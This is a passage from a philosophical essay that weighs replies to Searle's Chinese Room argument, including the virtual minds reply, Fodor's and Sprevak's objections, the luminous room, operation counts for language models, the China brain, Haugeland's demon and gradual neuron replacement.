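That last point is correct, but it doesn't help Harnad much. It shows that an operator can be ignorant for more than one reason. Perlis needs to claim only that the operator would be ignorant whether or not there was a second mind.

Harnad also objected to how his opponents treated Searle's testimony. Unlike a computer, Searle can contradict people who say that running the program produces understanding, but they find a reason to dismiss him as soon as he does. Harnad described this as disqualifying the witness. His complaint is partly fair, because a theory gains no support from surviving testimony if no testimony could count against it. But if Cole is right about the porridge, Searle would honestly say the same thing whether or not running the program produced understanding, so his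 testimony isn't evidence against the theory.

Harnad seems to me to have the stronger argument about what a "virtual mind" is. He said that the phrase means only a system of symbols that we can interpret as if it had a mind. We can interpret a simulated fire as a fire, but it doesn't burn anything. If the only evidence for a second mind is that the Chinese answers make sense, its believers have the same evidence that people had before Searle wrote. Perlis admitted that he knew of no proof that computationalism is true, and said he was only denying that Searle had disproved it.

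### Penrose on disembodied understanding

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose criticised the virtual mind reply in 2002. He doesn't believe any computation can account for consciousness, partly because of Searle's argument and partly because of Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined a version of the story in which the people of India do the processing together. He thought it very implausible that carrying out an algorithm would come with a "disembodied 'understanding'" that "does not impinge in any way" on the consciousness of the person doing it.

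The supposed understanding would depend on physical events, in the operator's brain if he has memorised the program and on paper if he hasn't, so "disembodied" is the wrong word for it. It would have a body in the sense that a running program has one, but not a body of its own.

The rest of the complaint is more interesting, especially when one man has memorised the program. Most of what our brains do never reaches consciousness, so an unnoticed process in the head is nothing strange. But the man attends to every step of this one. Can he really be conscious of all the steps and have no inkling of the understanding they produce?

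The operator can probably carry out every step without understanding Chinese, if there are enough steps. zinbiel compares him to someone reviewing a film after watching it one pixel at a time, who would have seen everything in the film but have no idea of the plot. The operator, too, sees each symbol but has forgotten most of them long before the sentence is complete, whereas a native speaker gets the meaning from the sentence as a whole. Penrose's objection would be stronger against a program short enough for a person to take in all at once, but no one expects a program that short to understand Chinese.

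His India example makes the point less well than the single operator does. As the Churchlands said of their many agents working in parallel, we should hardly expect someone who does a tiny share of the work to know what the work is about.

### Looking for the second mind

Christian Kaernbach tried to test the virtual mind reply on real people and reported a negative result in 2005. Instead of Chinese he used a finite field, a small system of numbers in which adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing always gives another number in the system. In a field with the five numbers 0 to 4, for instance, counting returns to 0 after 4, so 3 plus 4 makes 2.

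Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters. If A to E stood for 0 to 4, "3 plus 4 makes 2" would become a rule that D and E give C, and someone could learn such rules without suspecting that they had anything to do with arithmetic. His participants first worked from a table of rules, like Searle's man in the room, and then learned the rules by heart, like the man who has memorised the program. They mastered the rules, but those he hadn't told about the numbers reported no knowledge of what the letters meant.

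So far this is what Searle would predict. Since a hidden understanding wouldn't show up in what people said, Kaernbach also measured how long they took over each problem and compared their times with those of a control group who knew what the letters stood for. Knowledge of numbers might affect which problems are slow and which are quick. If the same problems were slow and quick for both groups, the uninformed group might have had some knowledge of the numbers without being aware of it.

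The two patterns were quite similar, but Kaernbach could explain the similarity by how much people had to hold in memory and by the way one response prepares the next, which both depend only on the symbols and rules. He found no trace of tacit knowledge of what the letters meant.

The experiment supports Searle's description of the man. If people who memorised rules for symbols had regularly picked up the meanings without noticing, the man might have done the same, and that would have counted against Searle's description. The experiment is a much weaker test of the virtual mind reply, because nobody thinks that a table for a small field is the right program for producing a mind. Both sides should have expected the negative result from rules like these.

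The measurements would also have missed a second mind even with a much better program. Kaernbach looked for knowledge of numbers in the people who followed the rules, but according to the reply, the understanding belongs to someone else. Reaction times measure how long the operator takes to find and apply a rule. If Anna is slow to turn the card, we wouldn't expect her delay to reveal what a mind that depended on her work understood, just as a slower processor wouldn't change the value a chess program assigns to its queen.

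Hayes imagined tests of a different kind in the debate with Harnad. You put a question in Chinese to the man who has memorised the program, and while you wait for the answer you ask him in English how it's going. He might tell you to shut up because he is trying to keep track of the rules, or he might behave like a Chinese speaker who doesn't know English, and perhaps ask you in Chinese what those strange noises are. You could also suggest going for a coffee, or ask in Chinese what he has in his left trouser pocket. Hayes wondered whether the Chinese speaker would deny all knowledge of trousers, or whether the man's hand would reach down to check without his knowing why.

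Harnad replied that answering the pocket question takes more than symbols. A program that only takes in and gives out Chinese text can't move a hand, so if the man's hand searched his pocket, that would show he had acquired something besides the program. The questions about English and coffee avoid this problem, but their results would be hard to interpret. A man who told you to shut up could still have Perlis's second mind, which would pause while he dealt with you and know nothing of the interruption. If he answered only in Chinese, we would know that something had taken over his behaviour, but Searle would still ask whether it understood what it was saying.

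Hayes thought the English-speaking answer would instead show that the man isn't running the program. A man who can break off the conversation and go for a coffee is, in Hayes's view, only pretending to be a computer that is running it.

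## Whether a person following rules runs a program as a computer does

Defenders of the systems reply accept that the program is running. Hayes disputes this, objecting that the man is only pretending to be a computer. If the man isn't running the program, his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about what happens when something does run it.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, lists this objection among the common replies to his argument. It says that once a conscious agent goes through the steps, "it ceases to be a case of implementing a program at all". He doesn't answer it separately, but says that all the replies on his list fail to address the difference between formal symbols and mental contents. Someone can accept that difference and still think that Searle has chosen a bad example of a computer. Searle didn't share that doubt, and in *Is the Brain a Digital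 Computer?* he again offers himself as an example of a computer that could run the steps.

### Reading a rule and being built to follow it

Anna's odd-or-even program can run without anyone reading rules. A lever in a chute could run it, if the lever leans either left or right and each falling marble knocks it to the other side. If the lever starts on the left and we drop three marbles, it goes right, left and right again, and we can take "right" to mean "odd". The chute contains no table of rules. Someone could write a table describing what the lever does, but the lever would behave the same way without it.

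A processor is much more like the lever than like Anna. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, nothing inside a computer literally reads the data or knows what a symbol is. Voltages make transistors change state, and people choose to describe the voltages as numerals. When programmers say that a processor "reads" an instruction, they mean that a pattern of voltages arrives and switches some circuits on and others off. The operator, by contrast, sees a sentence in English, understands it, wants to follow it, and does so.

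John Haugeland disagreed in part, arguing in 2002 that we can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if we think of its processor as responding to the commands as meaningful. Boden had written earlier that a program's effects on the machine give the program "a toehold in semantics". But in the sense they describe, a command means only what it makes the machine do. A processor that "understands" an instruction to add two numbers needn't understand anything about hamburgers.

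The difference between obeying a rule and being built to follow it is also less sharp than it looks. Light from the page reaches Anna's eyes, and her brain produces her response. If she needed a second rule to tell her how to read the first, and a third to tell her how to read the second, she would never turn the card. So at some level she too is built so that one state causes the next. But in her case the causes include what she understands and wants, and we need to know whether that stops her from running the program.

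On one common account, held by Chalmers, Ned Block and Haugeland, a system runs a program only if the program describes what the system would have done with other inputs, as well as what it did. They were answering Searle's later argument that the molecules in a wall could count as running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in their movements matches it. The wall fails their test because it would not have responded properly if someone had pressed a different key. Anna passes because she would have drawn a circle if the strip had held four strokes. She might get bored or misread a rule, but computer chips can also fail, by overheating or losing power. By this standard, a careful and willing man with a book and paper is running the program.

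### Fodor's change of mind

Jerry Fodor, one of the main developers of the computational theory of mind, accepted in his 1980 reply to Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. He thought the symbols must also have the right causal connections to the world, and that a man sitting in a robot's head does not provide them. But he argued that Searle was wrong to infer from this that no causal connection would be the right kind.

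By 1991, in "Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room", Fodor thought that the man also interferes with the program itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his new condition was that a system instantiates a program only if each symbol is the proximate, or immediate, cause of its effect. In the room, a symbol doesn't directly cause the next one to appear, because the man has to look at it and produce the next one. Fodor concluded that the room does not instantiate the machine that the brain instantiates. The room is therefore irrelevant to the claim that anything "strongly equivalent" to a Chinese speaker's brain would speak Chinese. Strong equivalence means, roughly, going through the same internal steps as well as giving the same answers.

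Searle called Fodor's objection "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had received. He took Fodor to be claiming that the man fails to implement the steps precisely because he sets out to implement them, and wrote that Fodor "offers no argument for this extraordinary claim".

Searle's complaint is partly fair, because the condition looks designed to exclude the room. The people whose job title was "computer" in the 1940s also carried out the steps intentionally, and it would be strange to conclude that they never computed anything. It is also hard to say what counts as a proximate cause. Wires, amplifiers and often an interpreter program come between a symbol in a computer's memory and its effect. If Fodor rules out all of these, ordinary computers don't run programs either, but if he rules out only people, he has to explain why a person can't play the same role as an amplifier.

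He could have said that an amplifier responds to the voltage of the signal, whereas the man responds because he wants to follow the rules. The same symbol would have a different effect if the man wanted to go home. We can't explain what happens next in the room without mentioning his wishes and his knowledge of English, and neither is in the Chinese program. According to Fodor's theory, one thought leads to another in a Chinese speaker's brain because of the form of the thoughts, without anyone having to decide that it should.

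This suggests that the room and the brain get from one symbol to the next in different ways, even if the symbols come in the same order. It supports Fodor's claim that the room isn't the same machine as the brain, but not his further claim that Searle in the room fails to instantiate a Turing machine at all, since Turing's own paper machine worked as the room does.

Fodor's condition also makes strong AI a more modest theory. Strong AI was attractive because it required only the right program. Fodor's condition adds a requirement on how the hardware moves from one symbol to the next. The condition doesn't restrict what the hardware is made of, so it is consistent with implementation-independence in a narrow sense. But Searle can ask why the way the hardware moves between symbols should make the difference between understanding Chinese and not understanding it.

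### Programs that the room can't run

A critic can also accept the man as hardware but doubt that he can run everything. Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, makes this objection. Sprevak differs from most critics in agreeing that there is no understanding of any kind in the room, as *Kineska soba i identitet programa*, an article on his objection, points out. His argument goes roughly like this:

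1. Searle concludes that no program is enough for understanding.
2. The room supports this only if it can run any program, because it can't be a counterexample to a claim about a program that it doesn't run.
3. Searle relies on the Church–Turing thesis to show that the room can run any program.
4. The thesis doesn't show this, and the room can't in fact run every program.
5. So understanding may still consist in running a program, as long as it is one that the room can't run.

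Churchland and Churchland (1990) explain the Church–Turing thesis in *Could a Machine Think?*. According to Alonzo Church's thesis, if any rote procedure can turn an input into the right output in finite time, then so can a finite set of operations applied repeatedly. Turing showed that a very simple machine can carry out those operations. An ordinary computer with enough memory and time can therefore compute any rule-governed function.

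A function here is a pairing of inputs with outputs, while a program is a way of getting from one to the other. You can find 7 times 8 by adding up eight sevens or by looking in a multiplication table. These are different programs for the same function. Churchland and Churchland note that machines running "quite different programs" can compute the same function. So the thesis suggests that the man could give the right Chinese answers, but not that he could do so by running the program that matters.

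In his 1990 article, Searle fails to distinguish the function a machine computes from the steps it takes to compute it when he argues that parallel processing makes no difference. He first writes that a serial machine can compute any function that a parallel machine can, which is a standard result. A few paragraphs later he writes that "any computation that can be done in parallel can be done in serial". If "computation" means the steps, this is false, because one man can't carry out the steps of a program that requires a thousand processors to act at the same moment.

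### Simulating the steps

The man could still work through the thousand processors one at a time, keeping a sheet of paper for each and working out what every processor does at one moment before moving on to the next. With enough paper and time, he could simulate any program that a digital computer can run.

The question of whether the man in the room is running the program is awkward for Searle, because he insists that simulating something does not duplicate it. He points out that ping-pong balls can model water molecules, but a pool full of them won't make a swimmer wet. A critic could say that the man has likewise only modeled the Chinese program, so his report is not evidence about the program itself. Searle's best answer is that programs, unlike water, are purely formal. If a man writes the symbols a program requires, in the places it requires them, he has carried out its steps and not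 just modeled them.

The answer is less convincing when timing is part of the program. Suppose a program sends out two signals and acts on whichever arrives first. The man can write "A arrives at moment 3, B arrives at moment 4" and act on A, but he only has a record of one signal arriving before the other. Neither did so in his room. Someone who thinks a mind needs things to happen together in real time, perhaps because we see a face and hear a voice at once, could object that the man has left out something essential. They would need evidence that a mind needs this, and Searle might welcome the idea, since it makes the mind depend on how a physical process unfolds as well as on which symbols it produces.

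Sprevak's objection also gives little support to the view that an ordinary computer could understand Chinese. A simple computer's processor carries out a long list of elementary instructions, and the man could follow the same list in English. He would be doing the processor's job, not imitating it with a different program. Searle notes that researchers in 1990 usually ran their "parallel" neural networks on serial machines, which dealt with the units in turn. If those machines really ran the networks, a man who deals with the units in turn can run them too. Today's AI chips do many multiplications at once for speed, but a person could do the same multiplications one after another.

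A program that escapes Searle's argument in this way must therefore be one that ordinary computers can't run either, except by simulation. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope of the Church–Turing thesis* argues that some formal systems can express more than a Turing machine can, and that this resolves the Chinese Room argument. If minds depend on such systems, the man with his rule book can't run them, but neither can the digital computers that strong AI was about. This reply saves the idea that minds are computational by giving up the claim that Searle set out to refute.

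### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they don't think he can show this by describing a man at work and observing that no understanding seems to be present. They compare his argument with an imaginary one against James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

In a thought experiment, a man stands in a dark room and pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, this sends out electromagnetic waves, so there ought to be light, but the room stays pitch-black. An opponent of Maxwell concludes that electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light, just as Searle concludes that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

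The opponent is wrong because the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about a million billion. At one movement a second, the waves would be some 300,000 kilometres long, whereas those of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Maxwell could truthfully have said that the room was full of invisible radiation of the same kind as light, but his audience would probably have laughed. Churchland and Churchland think he should have said instead that the experiment showed nothing either way and that the matter needed further research. They think defenders of AI should say the same about the Chinese room.

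Searle replies that the two cases differ because light is explained causally, by physical waves, whereas formal symbols have no physical powers for research to discover. He thinks it scientifically out of the question that a computer gives off consciousness as it gives off heat. But if it did, the consciousness would come from the hardware, which is irrelevant according to strong AI.

Chalmers parodies the first part of this reply with an argument retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are formal, form isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is to argue from what a recipe is on paper to what happens when somebody follows it. Searle could answer that crumbliness depends on the ingredients, since nobody can bake a cake out of sand. The parody shows that the argument is bad, but it doesn't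 settle whether understanding depends on what a system is made of.

Steven Pinker (1997) used the luminous room to argue that Searle had slowed the mental computations down so far that we no longer recognise them as understanding. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because frequency is part of Maxwell's theory, which therefore predicts that the room will look dark. A program is normally just a list of steps, and the list is the same whether it runs at one step a second or a billion. As Harnad pointed out, anyone who blames slowness for the apparent lack of understanding has to add a claim about speed to the computational theory of mind.

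Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence because a creature that can't work out what matters around it in time to act isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. Maudlin disagreed, holding that extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking. Their views may be close. Taking a week to realise that a car is coming is a serious defect, but someone who needs a week to read a letter may still understand it perfectly well.

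### How long one word would take

Readers usually imagine Searle doing far too little work. SelfAwarePatterns' *The problems with the Chinese room argument* (2019) says we picture him going through a few dozen or perhaps a few hundred steps. It estimates that a brain goes through at least hundreds of billions of events to take in a question and answer it.

A large language model gives us a more definite figure. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by calculating with a fixed set of numbers called parameters. For most parameters, the model multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter for each token. Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave this rule of thumb in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, and it assumes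 that the model uses all its parameters for every token, which many large models don't.

A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a person who did one operation a second and never slept would take roughly 4,400 years to produce a single token. A reply of 100 tokens would take 440,000 years. Most people would take even longer, because few can multiply two long decimals in a second.

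The rule book would be large but not impossibly large. At 1,000 parameters to a page and 500 pages to a volume, it would fill 140,000 volumes, and the man would have to consult all of them for each token.

### Listing the answers or computing them

The man could work much faster from a different kind of book that listed every possible conversation up to a given length, along with the next reply. He would only have to find the right entry and copy out the reply. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine like this, which philosophers call Blockhead.

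Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates how large the list would be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible conversations of 100 words. If the entries were in order, the man could find any of them with about 1,300 comparisons, by checking the middle entry and discarding half the remaining entries each time. But the book couldn't exist, because the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

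Choi also argues that any finite rule book that passes for a Chinese speaker must compute its answers to arithmetic questions, because there are infinitely many such questions and a finite book can't list all the answers. The argument assumes that an examiner may ask about numbers of any length. No human examiner could, and a real Chinese speaker would give up long before reaching a number with a trillion digits. For conversations of limited length, a list is possible in principle. But it would be too large to build, so any rule book we could actually build for open conversation would have to compute most of its answers.

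Anna's four rules compute. They work for a strip of any length, whereas a list would need a separate row for each number of strokes and would be useless after the last row. Searle doesn't say whether the man's book contains a list or rules that compute. He describes the man as "matching" Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols, which makes it easy to picture a list. Few people think that copying answers from a list involves understanding, since somebody else worked them out beforehand. Readers who picture a list may therefore agree with Searle for a reason that doesn't apply to programs that compute. Searle thinks neither kind of book is enough for understanding.

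Choi holds that the difference is decisive. On his definition, a system knows a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of independent answers it can give grows without limit. A rule book that computes can meet this condition, so he concludes that the book must know. He also claims that, wherever there is a standard of correctness, he can refute the premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. But he does this by treating meaning as choosing and ordering functions to yield correct outputs, and Searle's complaint is that correct outputs aren't enough. On Choi's definition, a short multiplication program knows multiplication, but Searle would deny that it knows anything.

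Fagan (2026), in *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety*, contrasts the same two kinds of system, one that stores a separate response for each input and one that reuses a compact set of rules. The two can behave equally well. Fagan divides a system's total successful output by the information it must store, and calls the result "operational consciousness". The contrast is useful, but the name isn't justified. Output adds up over time, so a system that works at a steady rate doubles its score by running twice as long, and nobody thinks a list of answers becomes more conscious that way.

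### What the numbers change

None of these figures contradicts Searle's principle, which is about what a program is sufficient for. If a program isn't sufficient for understanding, taking 4,400 years to run it won't make it sufficient. Philosophy Now's *Arguing with the Chinese Room* objects that the room could never approach a native speaker's speed, and that speed matters for passing the Turing test. This is a fair criticism of the story, in which the answers are supposed to be indistinguishable from a native speaker's. But Searle could fix the story by giving the people outside a transcript without times.

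The numbers weaken his evidence more, since that evidence is the report of a person who has run the program. In fifty years at one operation a second, a man would perform about 1.6 billion operations, roughly 1 per cent of the work for one token, so he would die before writing anything in Chinese. About ninety such men working in turn could finish the token, but none of them would have run the program or could tell us what running it is like.

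Searle could instead imagine a man who lives for millions of years or works billions of times faster than we do. Such a man is logically possible, but we have to guess what it would be like for him to attend to 140 billion operations between one word and the next.

The guess that such a man would still know no Chinese is probably right, because his rules don't give the meaning of any character. This is true however fast he works. But it is a fact about the rules, and we could have learned it by reading the book, without putting anyone in the room.

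## What changes when something else plays the hardware

Searle gave the operator a rule book and baskets of symbols in some versions of the thought experiment, and used plumbing or a gym full of people in others. Other writers have put the operator inside a brain. If strong AI is right, these changes should not affect whether there is any understanding, so long as the right program is running. But they do affect our reasons for saying there is none.

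### Water pipes and beer cans

Some critics told Searle that he had picked the wrong kind of program. They proposed replacing its script about restaurants with a simulation of the neurons firing, synapse by synapse, in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. They said that if we deny that a computer running this simulation understands the story, we seem to have to deny that the Chinese speaker does too.

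Searle replied by giving the man in the room a set of water pipes to operate, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, the man looks up in an English program which valves to turn on and off. Once he has turned the right valves, the Chinese answers come out at the far end of the pipes. Searle says that the man "certainly doesn't understand Chinese, and neither do the water pipes".

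We can't ask water pipes whether they understand Chinese, as we can ask the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when the hardware is water pipes, the man only helps the system's causal processes run, and Searle relies on our intuition that waterworks don't understand rather than on the man's own answer.

The man's report now matters little. Suppose an engineer fits every valve with a float, so that water arriving in one pipe opens or closes the next valve. The same answers come out without the man. Searle would surely still deny that anything understood Chinese, even with no man there to report that he didn't understand it. In 1990 Searle described other hardware that needed no operator, a computer made of old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills. He thought it absurd that such a thing must have thoughts and feelings if it runs the right program,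 and he didn't base that judgment on an operator's report.

The intuition about plumbing is much older than computers. The enlarged brain we can walk through comes from Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716), who imagined walking into a thinking machine as if into a mill. He concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance and not to a machine. Searle can't accept this conclusion, because he thinks brains are machines that think, no matter how little we would see if we walked among the neurons.

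So Searle needs to show how the pipes differ from a brain. He says that they copy only "the formal structure of the sequence of neuron firings" and leave out the brain's causal powers. Functionalists credit those powers to the brain's organisation, which the pipes share. According to the encyclopedia, Ray Kurzweil argued in 2002 that Searle's reasoning would also imply that brains don't understand, since they work by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters and by other mechanisms that mean nothing in themselves. We know that brains do understand, but that doesn't tell us what the pipes lack.

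Searle could also have the man learn the structure of the pipes and go through all the neuron firings in his imagination, so that there is again someone to report whether he understands Chinese. The man would still say that he didn't. But this repeats the case in which he memorises the program, and his report leaves it just as doubtful whether anyone else in his head understands.

### A stadium, a nation and a gym

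Other writers had used a crowd instead of a single operator well before 1980. In 1961 Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, published a story called "The Game", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium act as a digital computer. For four hours each student receives binary numbers from someone nearby, does a small calculation and passes the result on. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes that even the most perfect simulation of machine thinking "is not the thinking process itself".

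If we asked all 1,400 students whether they understood the Portuguese sentence, presumably they would all say no. But even together, their answers are weaker evidence than the answer of Searle's operator, who carries out every step. Each student carries out, on average, one step in 1,400, and would have no idea what the work was about whether or not the stadium understood anything.

The stadium probably doesn't understand Portuguese, simply because its program is so small. If each student did one step a second, together they would do about 20 million steps in four hours, roughly one seven-thousandth of the work that a model with 70 billion parameters does for a single token. Someone can believe in strong AI without thinking that so small a program understands Portuguese, whoever runs it.

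In 1974 the philosopher Lawrence Davis gave a talk at MIT about a giant robot that has telephone lines and offices full of people in place of nerves. Dennett later described the case. Suppose that, under some functionalist theory, pain is a particular pattern of causes and effects, and the office workers produce that pattern while doing their jobs. Under that theory, the robot is in real pain, even if all the workers are comfortable.

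Ned Block made a similar case famous in his 1978 paper "Troubles with Functionalism". Block imagined that everyone in China gets a list of phone numbers. At an agreed time, the citizens who serve as the input call the people on their lists, and anyone whose phone rings then calls the people on their own list. The callers don't have to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters. The lists make that pattern match the pattern of firing in someone's brain when that person is in pain. Block asked whether the population could plausibly be in pain when none of its members was.

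Block's citizens are closer to the parts of a brain than Searle's operator is. No one of them does all the work, and like neurons, they don't consult a shared rule book. The match is still rough, because China had a little under a billion people in 1978 and a brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each citizen would have to do the work of about 90 neurons.

Block was mainly interested in what pain feels like, but according to the encyclopedia, his example also applies to understanding a language. If the calls copied the brain of a Chinese reader, most of the citizens could truthfully say that they understood Chinese, but this would be no evidence that the pattern of calls produced any understanding, because they already knew the language. If the calls copied the brain of a Finnish reader, nearly all the citizens would say that they didn't understand Finnish. It is hard to see why their ignorance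 of Finnish should count for more than their knowledge of Chinese did.

In a 1990 article, Searle replaced the person in the room with a crowd. He was answering the Churchlands, who thought his argument applied to traditional programs but not to networks modelled on the brain. Searle imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall of many men who speak only English and carry out the operations of the network's nodes and synapses. The gym gives correct answers to questions in Chinese, but nobody in it knows any Chinese, and Searle says the system as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean.

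The Churchlands had suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features that no man in it has, just as a brain has features that no neuron has. Searle agreed that this was possible, but said it "has nothing to do with computation". He again relied on his claim that one man can do in series whatever the gym computes in parallel, so if the man doesn't come to understand Chinese by computing, the gym doesn't either.

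The gym isn't a separate piece of evidence against strong AI, since Searle bases his conclusion about it on the original room. Anyone who doubted that the man's ignorance showed anything about the rest of the room can have the same doubt about the gym. According to the encyclopedia, Copeland thought the mistake of arguing from part to whole was "even more glaring" there. He also denied that the theory behind such networks implies that a room full of people could simulate a brain.

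Searle's gym is also easier to picture than the crowd needed to simulate a brain. Kurzweil described a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, about 12,000 times the Earth's population. He asked who could say that such a system wasn't conscious, since we can't know the subjective experience of anything else. But our inability to know gives us no reason to think that it is conscious either.

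Harnad makes a similar point in *Harnad responds*. He writes that Searle can't imagine how "a gymful of boys" could be thinking, and that he himself can't imagine how a lump of neurons could. Harnad generally defends Searle, but he argues here that very little about meaning is obvious, and that we shouldn't rule out thinking in a crowd merely because we can't picture it.

### Haugeland's demon

In his 1980 comment on Searle, John Haugeland moved the operator into a brain. Dennett and Hofstadter describe the case in the commentary they added to Searle's paper in *The Mind's I*. In it, a woman's neurons can no longer release the chemicals that carry signals between cells, but a tiny, very fast demon lives in her brain. Whenever a neuron would have released its chemicals, the demon tickles the next neuron with exactly the same effect. Her brain works just as it would if she were healthy.

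Suppose she speaks Chinese and the demon doesn't. If we ask her in Chinese whether she understands a story, she will say yes. The demon, if we could ask him, would say he understood nothing and had just been stimulating cells. Haugeland asked whether Searle thought the woman still had intentionality.

Searle thought the woman did understand. As Dennett and Hofstadter report his answer, her neurons "still have the right causal powers" and "just need some help from the demon". They were delighted, because he had listened to the woman and ignored the demon, as they had wanted him to do all along. They matched her synapses to the bits of paper in the Chinese Room, the arrangement of her whole brain to the program, and tickling a synapse to writing down a squiggle.

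Searle's position is consistent because the demon only carries signals across the gaps between cells. The woman's neurons still do everything else, such as adding up incoming signals and firing when there are enough. The paper in the room does nothing like this. If understanding depends on what neurons can do, the woman has what it requires and the room may not.

But his answer weakens the original argument, because it implies that an operator who knows no Chinese can still do indispensable work in helping somebody else understand it. So an operator's ignorance doesn't by itself show that nobody understands. Searle has to appeal to causal powers to explain why it should show this in the room but not in the woman's brain, and his case that a program can't supply those powers relied on the example of the man in the room.

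Dennett and Hofstadter suggest that we can make up many such cases by turning five "knobs", which control the material, the level of detail, the physical size, the kind of demon and the speed. Searle's room has paper and symbols, a program that deals in concepts and ideas, and a human-sized demon who does one operation every few seconds. Haugeland's case has neurons and chemicals, describes activity down to the firing of single neurons, and has a tiny demon working at enormous speed.

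They then enlarge the woman's brain to the size of the Earth and give the job of carrying its signals to a man of ordinary size and speed. If a hundred trillion signals cross her synapses every second, and he delivers one signal a second, he will need about three million years for each second of her thought. It is now much harder to believe that she understands anything. Yet if her giant neurons still work as neurons do, Searle's reason for saying that she understands still applies. Part of our reluctance to believe that the room understands may likewise come from its size and slowness, which aren't among Searle's reasons for denying that it does.

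Changing the level of detail, however, changes the program. Someone could hold that copying a brain neuron by neuron is enough for understanding but that following a script about restaurants isn't. The philosopher Andy Clark took roughly this position in 1991, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He agreed with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but he thought Searle was wrong about networks. In Clark's view, what matters is how a system works at a fine grain. So a critic can't assume that whatever is true of the woman's brain is true of the original room. Comparing her brain with the water pipes is fairer, since the pipes also copy single synapses.

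### Neurons that don't know English

Cole's conscious neurons, which doubted that their joint activity could produce a mind, go further than Haugeland's demon. These operators make up the brain, so they do all of its work. Cole adds that they might think only in Chinese. Neurons that know no English would then still produce Cole, who understands English but no Chinese.

When neurons play the hardware, we already know that an English speaker understands English. None of the speaker's about 86 billion neurons does, but we would be wrong to conclude from this that the speaker doesn't either.

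Searle can easily accept this. He thinks real neurons have the right causal powers, and giving them private thoughts wouldn't take those powers away. Cole's example therefore shows only that we shouldn't decide whether a system understands English by asking the components that run it. It doesn't show that pipes or chips could understand English.

### Replacing the brain bit by bit

In *The 'causal power' of machines*, a comment on Searle's paper, the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn (1980) imagined surgeons replacing the cells of your brain with chips, a few at a time. Each chip gives the same outputs for the same inputs as the cell it replaces. Pylyshyn wondered whether Searle would say that you'd go on speaking exactly as you do now but would eventually stop meaning anything by it, and that your words would become, for you, just "certain noises that circuits caused you to make".

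The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an operator to this story. A disease disables one neuron in a patient called Otto. Surgeons put a tiny artificial neuron beside it, which Searle controls by radio from the Chinese Room, although neither he nor Otto knows this. When signals from Otto's other neurons reach the artificial one, a light goes on in the room. Searle looks up what to do and works some valves and switches, and the artificial neuron releases its chemicals just as the natural one would have. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more and more of Otto's neurons. The question is whether Otto will notice, and if so, when and why.

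The operator comes closer to the brain's role in this case than in any other. In the original room, he was like a brain with everything to do with Chinese moved to the shelves, and he had no connection with the hamburgers in the stories. Here his work replaces that of Otto's brain cells, and Otto's eyes and hands are still connected to the system. If Otto sees a hamburger, lights go on in the room. By the end, Otto's mind, if he still has one, depends on the operator and his equipment as it used to depend on neurons.

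At the start, only one neuron has been replaced. Otto obviously still understands English, and Searle would agree, since he said as much about the woman with the demon. At the end there are only artificial neurons and a man with valves, which is very like the water pipes, and Searle said that nobody understood anything there. Yet whether the man controls one neuron or all of them, he reports that he doesn't understand what Otto is saying. So we can't tell from the man's ignorance whether Otto's understanding disappears along the way, or where.

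Searle has two consistent replies. The first is that an artificial neuron may match a natural one's inputs and outputs but lack other causal powers that understanding requires, so Otto gradually stops understanding. Searle doesn't have to name the neuron that makes the difference, just as heaps of sand exist even though no particular grain turns a few grains into a heap. The second is that the artificial neurons might have the right powers, in which case Otto goes on understanding because of what they do as physical things, not because anyone is running a program. In 1990 Searle wrote that, for all we know, a thinking machine made of silicon chips might be possible.

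Nobody could tell which reply was correct by talking to Otto. The artificial neurons send the same signals to his mouth as the natural ones would have, so he will say that he feels fine and understands every word. Even if his words had begun to sound like noise to him, he couldn't tell us. If he noticed the change privately, his noticing would have no effect on anything he said or did, unlike any noticing we are familiar with.

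Dennett and Hofstadter complain that Searle gives us no clear way to tell when genuine meaning has vanished. Searle could rightly answer that there can be a fact about Otto's mind even if we can't discover it. But the man in the room was supposed to be a way of discovering such facts. In Otto's case we can question two people. One would say that he understands, whatever the truth is, and the other would say that he doesn't.

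The table puts the cases side by side.

| Case | What does the work | Does it have a mind of its own? | What supports "no understanding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original room | A man with a rule book and paper | Yes | His report, if it applies to more than him |
| Water pipes | A man turning valves, and the water | The man does | The intuition that plumbing can't understand |
| Beer cans and windmills | Machinery | No | A similar intuition, with nobody to ask |
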